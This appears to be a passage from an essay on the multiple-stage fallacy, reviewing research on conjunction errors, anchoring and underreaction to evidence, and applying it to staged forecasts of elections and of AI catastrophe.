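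McGrew's criticism also applies to forecasts, except that a forecaster does not yet have the evidence for the later steps, which a historian has and is wrong to leave out. A low product can therefore be a fair estimate when it is made. As evidence arrives, though, the forecaster has to re-estimate every remaining stage. Someone who instead crossed off the finished stages and multiplied Silver's original figures for the rest would have reached 25% for Trump in March 2016.

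## Do people misjudge long chains in the way the charge says?

Kaufman asked for more examples because the charge depends on the claim that people usually get too low an answer when they split an event into stages and multiply. That is a claim about how people reason, so no theorem can prove it. For more than fifty years, psychologists have studied how people judge combinations of events, and their best-known results seem to show that people's estimates are too high.

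### Judging the whole at once

In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of such events. They overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. Both judgements were too close to the probability of the single events in the series.

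For example, if nine-tenths of the marbles in a bag are red, the chance of drawing seven reds in a row, with each marble put back before the next draw, is about 48%. Someone whose estimate is pulled towards 90% will think this a better bet than a coin toss. If only a tenth of the marbles are red, the chance of drawing at least one red in seven tries is about 52%, but someone whose estimate is pulled towards 10% will think this a worse bet than a coin toss.

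This helps Soares's case. People who glance at a list of ten conditions for survival, each with a 90% chance, will probably guess that the chance of meeting all ten is higher than 35%, which is what the numbers multiply to. They will also underestimate the chance that at least one of ten separate, unlikely failures happens. But the same bias would lead people to overestimate the chance of an AI catastrophe if they hear it described as a series of likely steps.

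Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, documented a cruder error, the conjunction fallacy. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations, to 142 students and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Practising physicians made the same mistake in their own field. When they ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood, an average of 91% put an unlikely symptom combined with a likely one above the unlikely symptom alone.

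The test closest to AI forecasting involved 115 people at a 1982 forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Adding the invasion, a possible cause of the suspension, more than tripled the average estimate, although both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

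Tversky and Kahneman think people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together, so the first judgement raises the second. Multiplying guards against this. A forecaster who gave the invasion a 1% chance, and a suspension after an invasion a 30% chance, would get 0.3% for both, and would then have to give the suspension on its own at least 0.3%. Some training in statistics also helps. On one version of the Linda question, 82% of untrained students made the mistake, compared with 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

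These studies don't refute Yudkowsky, because nobody in them multiplied probabilities. People can overrate a chain when they judge it as a whole and still underrate it when they multiply their estimates for its links. But the studies mean that a product isn't wrong just because it is lower than someone's first impression. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Kaufman said that friends had mostly convinced him about cryonics until he tried a staged estimate, which made him far more sceptical. The stages may have misled him, or his first impression may have been too hopeful, as Bar-Hillel's results would suggest for a plan that needs about thirty things to go right.

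### Answers that lean towards equal shares

Yudkowsky's complaint about middling answers has better support. Fox and Clemen found in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) that people's probabilities depend on how a question divides up the possibilities, and lean towards an equal share for each one listed. They suspect that people start from equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know. On this account, someone asking in August 2015 whether Trump would win the nomination started from 50%, while someone asking which of the 17 main candidates would win started from about 6%.

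Each stage of a forecast is a yes-or-no question, so its starting point is 50%. Forecasters who adjust too little will leave their estimate for each stage too close to 50%, as Yudkowsky says. But the same habit affects different kinds of lists of stages very differently.

Clemen and Ulu, in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008), model a judged probability as a mixture of the support for an event and its equal share, which is the probability it would get if the total were split evenly among the listed possibilities. Suppose a forecaster's evidence supports a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe, and each answer gives three-quarters of the weight to the evidence and one-quarter, an invented figure, to the equal share. Suppose also that the items in each list of six are equally likely.

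| What the forecaster does | Estimated chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Multiplies the chances of six steps that catastrophe requires | 8% |
| Asks whether there will be a catastrophe | 22% |
| Asks which of five kinds of catastrophe will happen, if any | 30% |
| Multiplies the chances of six conditions that survival requires | 60% |

The pull towards 50% causes the largest error when the items on a list are nearly certain, as the conditions for survival are. If survival has an 88% chance, six equally likely conditions must each have a chance of about 98%, and the pull lowers the estimate for each to 86%. The six steps to catastrophe each have a chance of about 70%, and the pull lowers those estimates by only five points.

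Warning forecasters about overconfidence may not help. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post reports him as saying that research shows people who have heard such warnings do not consistently correct too little, but are bad at judging whether they have corrected too little or too much. If so, a forecaster who lowers an estimate from 98% to 90% to be safe has no good way of knowing whether the new estimate is better.

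People also find an event more likely when its description spells out the ways it could happen, according to the support theory of Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994). Their probabilities for the parts often add up to more than their probability for the whole. Naming even one cause can raise the estimate. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. They asked another group about such a flood caused by an earthquake in California. The first group's average estimate was 2.2% and the second's was 3.1%, although the first question covers every flood in the second.

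A list of ways to fail should therefore make failure seem more likely. A list of conditions for survival probably has a similar effect, because each condition also describes a way to fail. For example, a reader who learns that an organisation must keep its secrets will imagine a leak. Cappelen and colleagues' list of four ways to survive should instead make survival seem more likely. This is another reason to write out both sides, as Soares suggested.

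### Imagining a success and seeing one

Yudkowsky tentatively claimed that an imagined surprise changes people's minds less than a real one, and wondered whether this was "some sort of reverse hindsight bias". Four years earlier, *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) had tested almost exactly this claim.

In their third experiment, they asked 60 Princeton undergraduates about the 1992 presidential election in 20 states whose results were hard to guess. Most of the students were born around the time of the election. One group of 20 students watched the experimenter look up whether Bill Clinton had won a particular state, then estimated the chance that he had the same result in a second state. Another group made the same estimate after only supposing that he had won or lost the first state. A control group estimated the second state's result without hearing about the first.

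The control group's average answer was 51%, compared with 53% for students who supposed the first result and 64% for students who learned it. The two states had the same result in 60% of cases, so one state's result was useful evidence about the other's. The students who only supposed the first result made almost no use of that evidence, and their accuracy scores were no better than if they had answered 50% every time.

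Estimates that average seven points too low compound into a large error over several stages. A forecaster who gave 53% instead of 60% at each of five later stages would end up with a product little more than half the correct one. This would happen whether the stages led to catastrophe or to survival, provided that success at one stage makes the next more likely. When stages compete for the same few years, a forecaster who reacts too little to an imagined success will make the product too high.

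The team's other two experiments, with 40 students each, show that supposing does not always pull answers towards the middle. The students saw a pack of cards, each with an animal and a colour, and one student drew a card. Some saw half of the card and guessed the other half, while others only supposed what the first half showed. Both groups gave about the same average answer, but those who supposed were further from the truth. They were 16 points off in the first experiment, against 9 for those who saw half the card, and 21 against 13 in the second. In the first experiment, their answers were also further from 50%.

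*Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2024) found a clearer tendency to react too little to evidence. In an online experiment, 450 people were told how many blue and orange balls two bags contained. A computer picked a bag at random and drew a ball from it, and participants estimated how likely it was to have come from each bag. Their answers were off by about 7 points on average when they saw the ball's colour, and by about 11 when they had to imagine a colour. If a ball's colour should move someone from 50% to 80%, then by the paper's estimates it would move a person who saw the ball to about 74% and a person who imagined it to about 70%.

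So even people who see the evidence tend to react too little. Yudkowsky advises asking what one would believe after watching the earlier stages succeed, but a forecaster who did this perfectly might still be too cautious, since the imagined future self would also underreact. The markets' 74% for Trump in March 2016 may reflect the same underreaction.

A third group in the same experiment estimated the answer for both colours side by side. This removed the extra error when blue and orange balls were equally strong evidence for different bags, but did not help when one colour was stronger evidence than the other. Forecasts usually resemble the second case. In the earlier six-stage example, a failure is much stronger evidence about the institutions than a pass. Imagining both outcomes of each stage is therefore unlikely to remove this error from forecasts.

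Aina and colleagues also asked academic economists to predict the result for this third group. Of the 38 who replied, 37% expected the side-by-side estimates to be more accurate than estimates made after seeing the ball, and 61% expected no difference. Only one expected them to be less accurate, which is what happened. If specialists in beliefs and expectations did not predict this, forecasters probably won't notice the error in their own work.

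These experiments are limited tests of the charge. They compared different people, so they did not check whether a forecaster's conditional estimate matched that same forecaster's opinion once the condition had come true. Each also involved a single piece of evidence, usually a dull one. Watching Trump win primary after primary is more vivid than seeing an orange ball, which may widen the gap between imagining evidence and seeing it.

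### Does splitting a question improve the answer?

Multiplying and guessing the whole directly can both be biased, so a forecaster needs to know which does better. The forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who were surprised that only a few studies had tested forecasts built from parts against those of a control group. They thought many proposals for splitting rested on "an act of faith". They also repeated a warning that splitting can make forecasts worse if the parts are less familiar than the whole or if answering many questions tires people out.

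The successes they describe mostly concern series of figures over time, such as sales. In one study, people forecast better when they estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random variation separately. This has little in common with estimating a chain of conditions. Sales forecasters can look at past seasons, but AI forecasters have no record of organisations building AGI.

Multiplying factors has helped people estimate quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, reanalysed two published studies and found that it improved accuracy on nine problems where the answers were extreme and very uncertain, but not on six problems without those features. This benefit may not carry over to staged estimates of AI catastrophe, even though that subject is also uncertain. When people estimate a quantity, some factors may be too high and others too low, so the errors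 partly cancel. The errors do not cancel if the true probabilities are all above 50% and the estimates are all too close to it. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and Conquer?*, also studied a different task from Silver's, namely how splitting an estimate affects the accuracy of whole probability distributions, which give a chance to every possible value of a quantity.

Two experiments come closer to the method in dispute. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions either directly or by way of a related event. To judge whether a city has over a million people, for instance, someone might estimate the chance that it is a capital, then the chance that it has over a million people if it is a capital and if it isn't. The indirect answers were more accurate, and more consistent when the students repeated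 the questionnaire.

This is good evidence for splitting, but not for the way Silver did it. The students' method covers every route to the answer, including those where the related event is false, while Silver estimated only the route on which every stage succeeds. Following every branch of a six-stage forecast would take up to 63 probabilities instead of six. Carlsmith's advice to put a common factor in its own premise, and to allow for success without it, is much closer to what the students did.

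Another experiment tested forecasts of compound events, in which two or more things all have to happen. People forecast these events directly and also gave the separate and conditional probabilities needed to calculate a forecast. The calculated forecasts were no better than the direct ones. The researchers took this as evidence against the divide-and-conquer approach, and it counts against Kaufman's view that working through the steps is generally a good way to make predictions.

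The forum post proposes an experiment in which four experienced forecasters spend 20 minutes on each question, randomly either splitting it into parts or not. Together they could complete 70 forecasts in under six hours, though that many would probably reveal only a large difference. A commenter pointed out that the answer must be "it depends", since only some questions split into parts that are easier to estimate. An experiment would be more useful if it varied the number of stages, because the charge predicts that forecasters will give the same question a lower probability when they divide it into ten parts than when they divide it into three.

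### Forecasts of things that have never happened

Very little of this research concerns rare and unprecedented events. The experimenters used cards, coloured balls, old election results and general knowledge because they could check the answers. The forecasters in Istanbul did consider rare events, but Tversky and Kahneman tested whether the estimates were consistent with each other, not whether they were accurate, which is almost impossible to check for a one-off catastrophe.

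It isn't clear which way the results would change for such events. If people start from equal shares and adjust for what they know, those who know very little should stay closer to the starting point, which would make middling answers a bigger problem for AI than for elections. But MacGregor and Armstrong found that splitting helped with the most uncertain quantities. Either finding would have to be extrapolated a long way to settle the matter for AI.

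Evidence from skilled forecasters is thin. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, a reader quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, which ran forecasting tournaments and identified the best performers. The participant recalled staged estimates as something "the top forecasters would use all the time" and did not remember anyone thinking them inaccurate. This second-hand memory, which comes without figures, suggests that good forecasters can use the method without ruining their results, at least on the project's questions, most of which had answers within about a year. Those forecasters also learned how their predictions turned out, so they could notice if multiplying the stages kept giving probabilities that were too low, but nobody has had that kind of feedback on forecasts of human extinction.

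The only evidence here about AI forecasts made in stages comes from the reviewers of Carlsmith's report. The forum writer who blamed the fallacy on too little trust in rival forecasters compared the probabilities these reviewers gave to Carlsmith's six premises. In thirteen of the fifteen pairs of premises, reviewers who gave one premise a higher probability tended to give the other a higher probability too. If positive and negative correlations were equally likely and the pairs were independent, the chance of two or fewer negative correlations would be only 0.4%.

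The writer rightly says to put almost no weight on this calculation. The pairs are not independent, since one reviewer who is pessimistic about everything can push up all fifteen correlations at once. The writer also left out one anonymous reviewer and had to fill in some of Soares's figures. The reviewers' figures were also rough. Open Philanthropy told reviewers in its *Alignment report reviewer questions* that it wanted only "a loose sense" of how far they believed each claim. One reviewer found it hard to give the main conclusion any probability, partly because they could not picture how misaligned AI systems would exert power.

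Even a reliable correlation would not show that the reviewers had made the mistake Yudkowsky describes. Each could have conditioned every premise correctly and still disagreed with the others about something that affects all six, such as how well institutions respond to danger. The correlation would matter to anyone who wanted to combine their answers. Suppose one reviewer gives every premise 90%, which puts catastrophe at 53%, and another gives every premise 30%, which puts it at about 0.1%. Someone who trusts them equally should put it at about 27%, the average of their final answers. Averaging their answers to each premise first gives 60% for all six, and multiplying those gives less than 5%.
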